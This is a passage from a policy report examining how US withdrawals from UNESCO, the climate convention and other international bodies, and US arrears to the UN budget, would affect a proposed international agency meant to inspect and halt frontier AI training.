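The same two laws could apply to a halt agency. If it were a specialized agency and admitted Palestine as a full member, the United States would have to stop paying it unless Congress allowed a waiver. The word "affiliated" in the 1994 law might also cover a treaty organization that has an agreement with the UN. Opponents could also cite that law against full membership for Taiwan, which the United States does not recognize as a state. A body with no UN link would probably fall outside both laws, though Congress could pass a new one.

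In the early 1980s, Congress barred payments to UNESCO if it implemented any policy that would license journalists. A similar law could bar payments to any agency that licenses American AI developers or inspects their data centers, which is much of what the ISIA would do. A single inspection could then cost the agency all of its American dues, a fifth of its income, even if the president supported the inspection. The inspectors would still have a legal right to enter, since a country that stops paying remains bound by the treaty, but the ISIA's council might hesitate to send them.

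### Cuts, debts and a second return

Before the ban, the United States owed 22% of UNESCO's dues, about $79 million a year. UNESCO cut its budget for 2012 and 2013 by 29%, from $653 million to $465 million. It reduced spending on staff travel by 73% and on consultants by 70%, abolished more than 40 posts and left many others unfilled. An emergency fund had raised $75.1 million by late 2013, about 40% of the amount cut.

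Irina Bokova, then Director-General, said that UNESCO had balanced its books but could no longer carry out its whole mission. Some experts were less worried, because UNESCO had kept many activities going during the first American absence. But donations could not fully replace dues. Japan paid for literacy classes for Afghan soldiers, for example, but UNESCO managed them through offices that depended on the core budget.

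By October 2017 the United States owed UNESCO more than $550 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017). The Trump administration cited this debt, which Congress had prevented two presidents from paying, as one of its reasons for leaving.

Biden was able to rejoin UNESCO in 2023 and resume payments because Congress had made a waiver possible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) quotes the State Department's argument that the waiver would help "counter Chinese influence". The committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, opposed the return. In the committee's *McCaul Questions Biden Administration’s Decision to Rejoin UNESCO*, he objected to paying $612 million in arrears and said officials had earlier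 promised the United States would not have to pay all of it.

The periods between reversals have become shorter. The United States spent almost 19 years outside UNESCO after Reagan's exit and 15 years inside after 2003. It then spent four and a half years outside, and will have been back for about three and a half when the third exit takes effect. Congress has done little to slow these changes. A 1984 bill that would have required the president to get its authorization before leaving failed, and presidents have since made the decision themselves.

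UNESCO can run a smaller program until a friendlier American president takes office. Waiting would not work for a halt agency, because an absence as long as the last one would let American developers train AI for more than four years without inspections, unless the United States kept a promise to give up its chips on leaving. The 20-year pause in *A Narrow Path* would span five presidential terms.

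### Preparing for the third exit

UNESCO was better prepared for the third notice. Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, said that American money now made up 8% of the budget and that private donations had doubled since 2018 (UN News, 2025). IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes this as protection against "America risk" and notes that some other UN bodies rely on the United States for as much as 40% of their money.

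The fall from 22% to 8% exaggerates the drop in UNESCO's dependence on American money, though, because the first figure is a share of dues and the second is a share of the whole budget, including donations. The American contribution was expected to be $75 million in 2025, only slightly less than in 2011, according to Smithsonian Magazine. UNESCO became less dependent mainly by raising more from other donors, and its core budget, which relies on dues, was still vulnerable to an American withdrawal.

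Azoulay said in July 2025 that UNESCO was not considering layoffs "at this stage", according to TASS. Within months, members were arguing over the 2026–2027 budget. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* reports that Britain, Argentina and the African group wanted no budget growth, and the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported that European governments were unwilling to cover the shortfall. Slides from UNESCO's oceanographic commission, IOC-UNESCO, show its budget falling from $21.1 million to $16.3 million. The commission planned to keep its staff, leaving $3.8 million for everything else. This 23% cut is close to the American share of dues, so the coming American exit is probably the main cause, although pressure from other members may have contributed.

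The United States had largely stopped taking part by then. In October 2025 the board chose Khaled El-Enany of Egypt as the next Director-General by 55 votes to 2, and the United States did not vote although it was still a full member, according to Al-Monitor (2025).

### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO did its main work on AI during the second American absence. Its members commissioned a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2019, and all 193 adopted it in November 2021. The United States had left at the end of 2018, so it had no vote at either stage. The text opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens by their behavior. It also says that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. UNESCO has since helped dozens of countries assess whether their laws and institutions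 are ready for AI.

Agreement was easier because the members took on few obligations. Under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation needs only a simple majority, whereas a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, needs two thirds. Governments must put a recommendation before their own authorities within a year and later report on what they have done, but UNESCO has no inspectors to check these reports. The constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within their domestic jurisdiction", which would rule out most of the ISIA's work. China accepted the passage on mass surveillance and has continued to use AI to watch its own population.

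The Recommendation is therefore good evidence that nearly every government can agree on principles for AI without the United States. It is much weaker evidence about a halt, because it contains no limit on training and no request that companies give up models. Countries that adopted it also had little reason to fear falling behind the United States, whereas a country that stopped training large models while American companies continued would have much to lose.

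In September 2026, before a meeting with Pope Leo XIV in Paris, El-Enany suggested that UNESCO could act as a "moderator" in the debate over AI's dangers, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). UNESCO could play this modest role without American money, since it already has meeting rooms and nearly every government as a member.

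## The January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies

Trump left the WHO and UNESCO through separate decisions, but on February 4, 2025, he also ordered a review of every other international body that the United States supported. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14199* (2025) gave Secretary of State Marco Rubio 180 days to examine all the intergovernmental organizations that the United States belonged to and supported, and all the treaties to which it was a party. Rubio had to determine which of them were contrary to American interests, whether they could be reformed and whether to leave. The same order kept American diplomats out of the Human Rights Council, stopped funding for the relief agency for Palestinian refugees and began a shorter review of UNESCO, which preceded the country's third exit from that body.

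Rubio's review was due in early August 2025. On January 7, 2026, Trump told every department to withdraw from 66 bodies as soon as possible. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 31 UN entities and 35 other bodies. Trump said he was still reviewing more of Rubio's findings, so the list may grow.

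The memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN entity as ceasing to take part in or fund it, as far as the law permits. Many of these entities have no membership to resign. Allison Lombardo points out in *Opting Out*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that UN-Water and UN-Oceans only coordinate the work of other bodies, so leaving them means no longer attending their meetings. The UN Democracy Fund pays for individual projects, and a donor that has stopped giving has in effect already left.

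The Department of Economic and Social Affairs is a stranger choice, because it is part of the UN's staff and draws on the regular budget. The United States cannot stop paying for it without withholding some of its UN dues. Brett Schaefer, who studies the UN at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Fox News that the choice "didn't quite make sense" and was more of a signal than an effective policy.

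Under this definition, a government can easily leave a UN organ. The WHO exit required a year's notice and left a disputed debt, whereas Trump could end American participation in UN Women or the Peacebuilding Commission with one memorandum. If the General Assembly set up a halt agency as a UN organ, a president who disliked it could leave the same way.

### UN and non-UN bodies

By the administration's count, just over half of the listed bodies are outside the UN, and several deal with security. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, helps European and NATO governments respond to sabotage and disinformation. An Asian agreement on piracy lets governments share reports of attacks on ships. The United States helped found the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Trump ordered withdrawal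 from all three even though they have their own founding texts and are not part of the UN system.

The split between 31 UN and 35 non-UN bodies is a poor measure of how UN status affects the risk of exit, though. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, is on the non-UN list even though two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. So is Education Cannot Wait, a fund for schooling in emergencies that UNICEF hosts. Moving both to the UN list would make the two lists equal, at 33 each. The UN list also includes the Register of Conventional Arms, which is a record of the weapons that governments report buying and selling, not an organization.

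A larger problem is that the memorandum does not give the number of bodies in each group that the United States had belonged to, so the share it left is unknown. The share is known for specialized agencies. The United States has left two of its 13 since January 2025, counting the WHO and UNESCO as gone. Two exits in under two years is not reassuring, although the absence of specialized agencies from the January list might suggest that this legal form offers some protection. Schaefer also named three others, for weather, food and intellectual property, among the bodies that could be next.

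Most of the 66 bodies cost the United States very little. Schaefer calculated that they received less than 3% of what it gave international organizations in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The administration proposed much larger savings through the budget, most of which did not depend on leaving any organization. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, the government budgeted $4.03 billion in core funding for 74 organizations in fiscal year 2024. Its 2026 request to Congress was $1.005 billion for 25 organizations, though it left room to add more after the review. Both figures exclude the development banks.

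### Does subject matter predict exit better?

Rubio called the organizations redundant, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, captured by hostile interests or "a threat to our nation's sovereignty, freedoms, and general prosperity", as Michigan Public reported. A critic could apply at least one of these criteria to almost any international body, so they do little to help predict the next exit. Rubio's objections in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post were more specific. He objected to diversity mandates, "gender equity" campaigns and "climate orthodoxy", and accused the organizations of trying to constrain American sovereignty.

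The table compares some of the bodies on the January list with others that the United States kept.

| Subject | UN entities on the list | Other bodies on the list | Bodies it stayed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Climate convention, UN-Oceans | International Renewable Energy Agency, International Union for Conservation of Nature | UN Environment Programme |
| Development and women's rights | UN Women, UN Population Fund | Colombo Plan Council | UN Development Programme, World Bank |
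| Peace and security | Peacebuilding Commission, Register of Conventional Arms | Global Counterterrorism Forum, Asian anti-piracy agreement | Security Council, IAEA, NATO |
| Trade and technical standards | International Trade Centre, UN Conference on Trade and Development | International Lead and Zinc Study Group | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Telecommunication Union |

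The climate bodies are the clearest evidence that a body's subject matter predicted whether the United States would leave it. Roughly a quarter of the 66 bodies work on climate, the environment or clean energy, and they include UN entities, independent treaty organizations and looser partnerships. The administration had already abandoned climate policy at home, and legal form did not protect bodies that worked on it. One exception is the UN Environment Programme, which American diplomats still deal with, though Lombardo notes that voluntary American funding for such bodies has stopped.

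Subject matter explains the choice of security bodies less well. The administration cares about terrorism and piracy, yet it left small organizations that work on both while staying in the Security Council, NATO and the IAEA. It probably stayed where the United States had more to lose by leaving. American airlines need common aviation rules, and the IAEA's inspectors help Washington monitor other countries' nuclear programs. Few Americans would notice the loss of a counterterrorism forum. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) gives another example of a useful body, the Great Lakes fisheries commission, which helps control parasitic sea lampreys. The commission received about as much American money in fiscal year 2025 as before, while many equally obscure organizations lost theirs.

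Subject matter and usefulness therefore both predict exit better than UN status does. The present administration would object to a halt agency's subject matter. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, criticizes the listed bodies for promoting "global governance", and an agency that licensed training runs in Texas would clearly be a form of global governance. Moving its headquarters or changing its legal form would not answer that objection. Washington might still value an agency that kept Chinese developers from building superintelligence, but only if it thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to accept inspections of American companies.

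Later withdrawals have followed the same pattern. In January 2026, the United States left the Venice Commission, a European panel on constitutional law that was on the list. On September 28, it gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which was not on the list. GRECO belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organization outside the UN. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, according to ETV Bharat's *US Withdraws From European Anti-Corruption Panel* (2026). American membership ends on December 31, according to Daitzman's *The Death of International Oversight*.

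GRECO is a useful comparison for a halt agency because its members examine one another. In 2023 they made 15 recommendations to the United States, including stricter rules on presidents' conflicts of interest, and asked for a progress report by June 2025. Daitzman found no published follow-up review. The State Department's stated reasons for leaving were the annual contribution and the lack of "tangible benefits to U.S. national security", so the recommendations may not have influenced the decision. But unlike GRECO, which could only make recommendations, the ISIA could have American hardware switched off.

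### Leaving as a bargaining move

A government sometimes announces an exit to get better terms. The Universal Postal Union, a specialized agency founded in 1874, sets the rules under which postal services deliver each other's mail. Those rules fixed what a foreign postal service paid the US Postal Service to deliver a small package. American officials complained that the rates let Chinese sellers ship goods to American customers more cheaply than American sellers could.

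In October 2018 the first Trump administration gave a year's notice that it would leave the union. At a special congress in Geneva in September 2019, the members agreed that the United States could set its own rates from July 2020, and Washington then canceled its notice. In an interview with Clary (2026), *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*, Brian Greenhill explains that the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have found that powerful countries have long used such tactics.

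The postal negotiation succeeded because Washington wanted something specific that the other members could concede. The January memorandum sets no conditions for staying, although the 2025 order had directed Rubio to consider reform. Lombardo thinks the second Trump administration has little patience for reforming institutions.

A halt agency would be very exposed to this kind of bargaining. A president could give notice of withdrawal and offer to stay if the other parties raised the limit on training compute for American companies. Higher postal rates cost foreign sellers some money, but a higher compute limit could allow the training runs that the treaty is meant to stop. If the other parties refused, they would risk losing a country that has many of the leading developers.

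### The climate convention

The most important treaty on the January list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992 as the basis for international climate talks. The Senate approved it that year without opposition. The United States would be the first country to leave it, according to the Sierra Club's *What's Next for Global Climate Action After Trump's Treaty Pullout?*.

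A party can leave the convention by written notice at any time after its first three years. The exit takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, or on a later date given in the notice. Unlike the ISIA draft, the convention does not require the party to give a reason.

It was unclear at first whether the United States would use this clause. Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith observed in Just Security that the memorandum described withdrawal only as ceasing to take part or pay, which would have left the United States a party. Some accounts nevertheless treat January 7 as the date of exit, including *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). The United States gave formal notice seven weeks later, on February 27, 2026, with effect on February 27, 2027, according to the depositary record (United Nations, 2026). It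 remains a party until then.

The Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions, is a separate treaty with a nearly identical exit clause. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Biden rejoined three months later. Trump gave notice again on January 27, 2025, and the second exit took effect exactly a year later, as the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) records. Only a party to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement after February 2027 would first have to rejoin the convention.

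The United States stopped working within the convention without waiting for the notice period to end. It sent no delegation to the annual climate conference in November 2025, three months before it gave notice. By January 2026 Rubio had closed the State Department's climate office, and the Environmental Protection Agency had for the first time withheld American emissions data from the UN, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). The convention requires its parties to submit this data but has no inspectors to collect it. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives traveled to the next conference, in Türkiye in November 2026, to press for cooperation. Their visit did not change the American position, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

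The ISIA would similarly depend on its members' registers of chip clusters. Its inspectors could check the registers, but they could do little about hardware they did not know about. A departing country is supposed to give up its large clusters during the year of notice, but its government could stop reporting during that time.

### Who can leave a treaty and who can rejoin

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, but it has no rule for leaving one. According to Biniaz and Galbraith, the mainstream view is that a president acting alone may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit, as it does here.

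Others disagree. NRDC's *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements* quotes Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, as saying that a president "does not have a general unilateral power of treaty termination". Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argues that if joining the convention required a two-thirds Senate vote, leaving it does too. She told AFP in January, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that her organization was considering legal action, but the administration gave notice of withdrawal the following month.

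The Supreme Court has never settled whether a president can withdraw from a treaty on his own authority. In 1979, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued Jimmy Carter over his notice that he would end the defense treaty with Taiwan. The court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Four justices thought the dispute was a political matter for the other branches to resolve, and a fifth said that Congress had not yet taken a stand against the president. A suit over the climate convention could easily fail for the same reasons, especially since Congress has not tried to keep the country in it. The withdrawal would then stand without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

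Whether a future president could rejoin without a new Senate vote is also unsettled. Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that the Senate's original approval normally survives a withdrawal, so a later president can rely on it. NRDC, an environmental group that favors returning, says this is clear to legal experts. However, some experts told Scientific American that the Senate's consent lapses when the country leaves, and Michael Gerrard, who teaches climate law at Columbia University, told Inside Climate News that both questions are open. An advantage of Galbraith's position is that a president who can end the country's membership alone could not also permanently cancel the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

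The difference matters a great deal for a halt treaty. The treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, which is very hard to get for any contested treaty. On the mainstream view, one president could then take the United States out by giving a year's notice. If Galbraith is right, the next president could rejoin quickly, but inspectors would have to find out what American companies had built in the meantime. If she is wrong, rejoining would require another 67 votes. A president could avoid the Senate by joining on his own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but a later president could still withdraw, as has happened twice with Paris.

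Congress could make leaving a treaty harder. In 2023 it passed a law to stop a president from unilaterally withdrawing the United States from NATO. Curtis Bradley, a law professor, told Reuters that Congress could do the same for other treaties but was unlikely to protect the climate convention, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026). The best time to pass such a law for a halt treaty would be when the United States joined, since the treaty would then have the support of at least two thirds of the Senate.

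No president has tested the NATO law, and there is some reason to doubt that a similar one would hold. *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* (Galbraith 2021) notes that the first Trump administration left that treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, in a way that conflicted with a mandate from Congress. Even a law that held would only keep the United States a party. The president would still decide whether officials submitted the chip registers and admitted inspectors.

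## The UN's unpaid dues, cash shortage and reform plan

A government can weaken an international body without leaving it, by not paying its dues. The United States is still a UN member, but on September 30, 2026, it owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service. A halt agency set up as a UN organ would probably draw on the regular budget, so its inspections would depend on governments paying their dues to the UN as a whole.

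### How the UN runs out of cash

The UN bills its members for the regular budget around the start of each year, and they have 30 days to pay. Only 55 of the 193 met that deadline in 2026. Others pay in installments or near the end of the year, and a few do not pay at all. The UN must still pay salaries and rent every month.

When dues fall short, the UN borrows from its own reserves. It first empties its Working Capital Fund, then draws on a Special Account, and finally takes surplus cash from closed war-crimes tribunals, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025), a summary of a briefing to the General Assembly's budget committee. The tribunal surplus was about $130 million in October 2024, as reported in the United Nations' *Member States’ Timely Payment of Assessments by Year’s End* (2024). That amount would cover about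 two weeks of the 2026 budget, and the UN had to draw on the surplus before the end of 2024.

After that, the UN can only spend less, which it does by freezing hiring and postponing other spending. It aimed to hold back $345 million in 2024 and about $600 million in 2025.

Until June 2026, these savings made the next shortage worse. Under a rule about 75 years old, the UN had to return unspent money to its members as credits against their future bills. The credits had to include money the UN had never received, and even members in arrears got them.

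Suppose the UN's budget is $3.45 billion, as it was in 2026, and it has no reserves. A country that owes 22% of the budget pays nothing, and everyone else pays on time. The UN can spend only the $2,691 million it collects, so $759 million of the budget goes unspent. Under the old rule, it then credits that $759 million to its members in proportion to their dues. The countries that paid get $592 million off their next bill, and the country that didn't pay gets $167 million off its debt. If the budget stays the same, the UN collects only $2,099 million in the second year, or 61% of the budget. Larger credits then reduce what it collects in the third year to $1,637 million, less than half the budget.

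The real decline was slower, partly because credits reached members about a year later than in this example. Mishra (2025), in *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, reports that the UN had to return $300 million at the start of 2026, close to what it had held back in 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that it could have to return $600 million in 2027, about 20% of the budget.

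Late payment contributed to the same cycle. The United Nations can do little with dues that arrive in November or December, because its budget year ends on December 31. Much of that money also went unspent and became credits.

### The collapse that did not come

UN members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget. In January 2026, Guterres wrote to all 193 ambassadors that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July.

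Press reports that month gave different figures for the American share of the debt. *US may lose its voting right in United Nations* put it at around $1.5 billion, while The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) gave nearly $2.2 billion. The larger figure includes the bill for 2026, which had only just fallen due. That bill, $759 million of a $3.45 billion budget, roughly accounts for the difference. Reports later in the year that the United States owed more than $4 billion also counted peacekeeping and the tribunals.

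In the spring Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, gave the budget committee a slightly later deadline, saying the regular budget had enough cash to meet its legal obligations until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). By April 30 the UN had collected $1.67 billion, about half of the year's dues. The United States owed $2.04 billion, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. Pollard expected the UN to collect 91.1% of the year's dues by December.

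The UN got through August without a financial collapse. By the end of April, 106 members had paid in full, the most by that point in 20 years. The UN had also abolished thousands of posts and was holding back spending. UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN* reports that China then paid $641.4 million on September 1, and that the United States paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping later that month. China's payment and the US payment to the regular budget together equaled almost five months of spending.

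The warnings had described what would happen if no more money came in, so they were not necessarily wrong. Ronny Patz, who studies UN finance at the German research institute IDOS, predicted in August that a large American payment would get the UN through the year with no reserves. Members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion at the end of September, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and a single country owed over 90% of the arrears. Unpaid peacekeeping dues had risen from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

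### The rule on credits

The members also changed the rule on unspent money, so that for a four-year trial the UN will return it only if it actually has the cash. The budget committee had failed to agree on this in March and put the question off, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). On June 30, when the UN had cash for only a couple more months, the committee agreed by consensus and the General Assembly adopted the change as resolution 80/270.

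Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, dates the change to July 2027, but the UN General Assembly's draft text (2026) applies it from the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. The earlier date fits better with what the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, told reporters. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), he said that without the change the UN would have given up $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million of peacekeeping money that July. The total is more than $1.5 billion in about a year.

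Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, said the resolution had prevented a financial collapse. Ramanathan was more cautious and said the real fix was for every member to pay in full. The example above supports him. Under the new rule, the UN would collect $2,691 million in the second year instead of $2,099 million, because it would not owe members credits for the missing $759 million. Its income would stop falling but would still be 22% short every year.

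### How close the United States came to losing its vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make exceptions, and the Secretary-General has no say in the matter. Venezuela has lost its vote under this rule.

For January 2027, the two years are 2025 and 2026. The table gives a rough estimate of the American position, using a 22% share of the regular budget and a 26.15% share of peacekeeping.

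| | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American dues for two years | $1.58 billion | $2.75 billion | $4.32 billion |
| Owed just before the September payments | $2.04 billion | $3.05 billion | $5.09 billion |
| Owed on September 30, 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

Before its September payments, the United States was well over the limit. This is consistent with The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, which quotes Eugene Chen, a former UN official, as saying that Washington would probably lose its vote in January if it paid nothing further. The September payments brought the debt down to almost exactly the limit. The estimate is too imprecise to show which side of it the United States is on, because the budget figures used here differ somewhat from the amounts the UN bills, and different assumptions put the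 limit between about $4.2 billion and $4.4 billion. Farhan Haq, a UN spokesman, said after the payments that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027. His statement is better evidence than the table because the UN has the exact accounts.

The United States will again risk losing its vote a year later. If the budgets stay about the same, it will owe roughly another $2 billion for 2027 and would have to pay about that much during the year to keep its vote in January 2028.

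The threat may have influenced Washington, which paid the week before the Assembly's annual meeting in September. But Washington did not explain the payment, and an American official had said in August that any money would depend on further UN reform. The sum is close to the American share of the regular dues for 2026, so Washington may simply have paid one year's bill. A similar threat from the WHO has not led the United States to pay so far, but the United States believes it has already left the WHO, while it still wants to vote in the Assembly.

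Losing its General Assembly vote would matter less to the United States than to most countries, because Article 19 applies only to the Assembly and the United States would keep its Security Council seat and veto. It could not vote on the UN's budget or on an Assembly resolution creating a halt agency. But it could still block a Council mandate for inspections, sanctions against a country that broke the ban, or the choice of the next Secretary-General.

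### UN80 and the next Secretary-General

Guterres began a reform program called UN80 in 2025, the year of the UN's 80th anniversary, to cut costs, merge overlapping offices and review the thousands of tasks governments have assigned to the UN. Cost-cutting has come first because of the cash shortage.

Guterres first proposed a regular budget of $3.715 billion for 2026, then lowered the request to $3.238 billion, which would have paid for 11,594 posts, 18.8% fewer than in 2025. At the end of December 2025 the members settled on $3.45 billion. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025) says the approved budget largely reflects his proposed 15% cut. But Varghese, in *United Nations braces for 19% job cuts after shrinking 2026 budget*, finds that it is only about 7% below the 2025 budget of $3.72 billion.

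The UN abolished 2,900 positions at the turn of the year, and Guterres later put the total at 3,116. More than 1,000 people had signed agreements to leave. He said that early planning and reassignments had greatly reduced the effect on staff.

The mergers completed so far are mostly administrative. The UN has combined its payroll operations, begun running shared administrative centers in New York and Bangkok, and moved some work to cheaper cities. Guterres can do much of this himself once members approve the money. Merging whole UN bodies or dropping old tasks is slower because the governments that created them have to agree.

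Guterres has proposed a budget of about $3.3 billion for 2027, which he describes as 1.2% below the 2026 level, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). The plan would move more posts, most of them to Nairobi, and downgrade 14 senior positions. The Assembly normally approves the next year's budget at the end of December. Guterres told members that efficiency could not make up for unreliable payments. The proposed cut supports his point, since it would save $40.8 million, about 3% of what the United States owes the regular budget.

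Guterres's second term ends on December 31, 2026. As of early December, governments had not chosen his successor, so the next secretary-general's views on UN80 were unknown. A candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reports that the Council held ten rounds of informal voting between July 30 and November 30, and no candidate met both conditions. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the most support, with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her. She runs the UN Conference on Trade and Development, one of the bodies Trump ordered the United States to leave in January. Three permanent members opposed Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. The ballots are secret, so it is not known whether the United States opposed either candidate.

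Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said the Council might have to consider a caretaker Secretary-General. The Charter has no procedure for a vacancy. A former UN official told Reuters that without a Secretary-General the UN might have trouble making key appointments and adopting a budget (Fakti.bg, *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres*, 2026). A dispute unrelated to AI could therefore have left an inspectorate run by the Secretary-General without a leader.

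### Washington's reasons for withholding

The American case is mainly about value for money. Waltz said the UN's budget had tripled and asked whether peace around the world had tripled too. In the budget committee, American diplomats have called for smaller headquarters and clearer, achievable tasks for peacekeepers. They want the UN to spend its money on what they consider its core work.

Withholding dues also gives the United States more influence over the budget than its one vote of 193, because it owes more than a fifth of the money. *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts* (Lachter, 2026) reports that the administration claims to have secured over $1 billion in cuts within six months, including $550 million from peacekeeping. The Assembly did approve a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for the year from July 2026, 10% less than before. But it is hard to know how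 many of the cuts resulted from American persuasion, since a UN without cash would have had to cut spending anyway.

Some of the administration's numbers are also doubtful. In December 2025 the American representative told the budget committee that the new budget saved $570 million "in our assessment" compared with the previous year. The whole budget fell by about $270 million, and the American share of that, 22%, is about $59 million. He may have meant the 15% cut that Guterres had proposed, which would have saved all the members together $577 million.

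Specific American objections account for little of the debt. Washington has withheld about $153.4 million for policy reasons, less than 4% of the total. This includes $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council and some of the money for the Palestinian relief agency. In 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, but the UN now charges 26.15%. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the difference adds about $62 million to the debt each year. American peacekeeping arrears grew by about $590 million in the year to September 2026, so the cap caused about a tenth of the increase. The rest comes from bills that Washington has paid late or not at all. Washington says the UN's total for the debt is much too high.

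Other governments reply that dues are a legal obligation and that a member cannot attach conditions to them. China's delegate called the largest contributor's arrears the "root cause" of the crisis, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026). Cuba's delegate said it was "incredible" that the richest country in the world had pushed the UN to the edge of collapse. Switzerland's delegate argued that each hiring freeze and canceled service made it harder to believe that the UN could carry out its members' decisions.

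The legal argument is strong, because the United States accepted these dues when it joined. China is a less convincing critic, since it paid its own 2026 dues only in September and owed $870 million for peacekeeping in April. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) blames both countries, among others, for forcing the UN to cut human rights and humanitarian work. Washington can reasonably argue that the UN should cost less, but withholding dues is a crude way to reduce spending because the shortage also affects work that the United States supports.

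### An inspectorate on the regular budget

A new inspectorate paid from the regular budget would be affected by every shortage, even if no government objected to its inspections. In 2025 the UN aimed to hold back about 16% of its budget. If it had spread the cuts evenly, an inspectorate with $100 million a year would have had to save about $16 million. The inspectorate could also lose funding because of a dispute over the Human Rights Council or peacekeeping.

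The UN still funds new investigative bodies. For 2027 Guterres proposed another $3.2 million for a mechanism that collects evidence of international crimes in Afghanistan, while cutting 60 posts from the UN's mission there, according to Khaama Press' *Guterres Proposes 60 Job Cuts at UNAMA* (2026). Investigators preparing future trials can usually manage with a delay in hiring, but AI inspectors would have much tighter deadlines. If a hiring freeze left the ISIA with too few people to review training runs, its staff would have to keep extending the 30-day deadline or let unexamined runs go ahead.

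Under the ISIA draft, by contrast, operators must switch off hardware that inspectors cannot check. A country that withheld money from the agency would therefore, on paper, risk closing its own data centers. In practice, the agency's council might hesitate to order a shutdown if the hardware went unchecked because the agency lacked staff.

Separate dues would protect an inspectorate from the UN's other disputes. The founders of a new agency could also write better financial rules than the UN's by requiring payment in advance, letting the agency keep unspent money, and suspending a member's vote after six months of arrears instead of two years. The ISIA draft includes none of these protections. But a separate agency would lose the help that a larger organization can offer in a shortage, as when the UN pools cash among peacekeeping missions.

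Separate dues would not prevent a government from withholding money from the agency itself. The WHO and UNESCO had their own dues, and American nonpayment still forced them into large cuts. The best protection would probably be a large reserve. If the United States owed 22% of the dues and paid nothing while everyone else paid in full, a reserve worth 88% of one year's budget would cover the shortfall for a four-year presidential term. But the United States would also owe 22% of the reserve, so the founders would need to collect it before any dispute began.

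## AI talks inside and outside the UN in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes reports, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI. Neither body can inspect a data center, demand a company's records or forbid a training run.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

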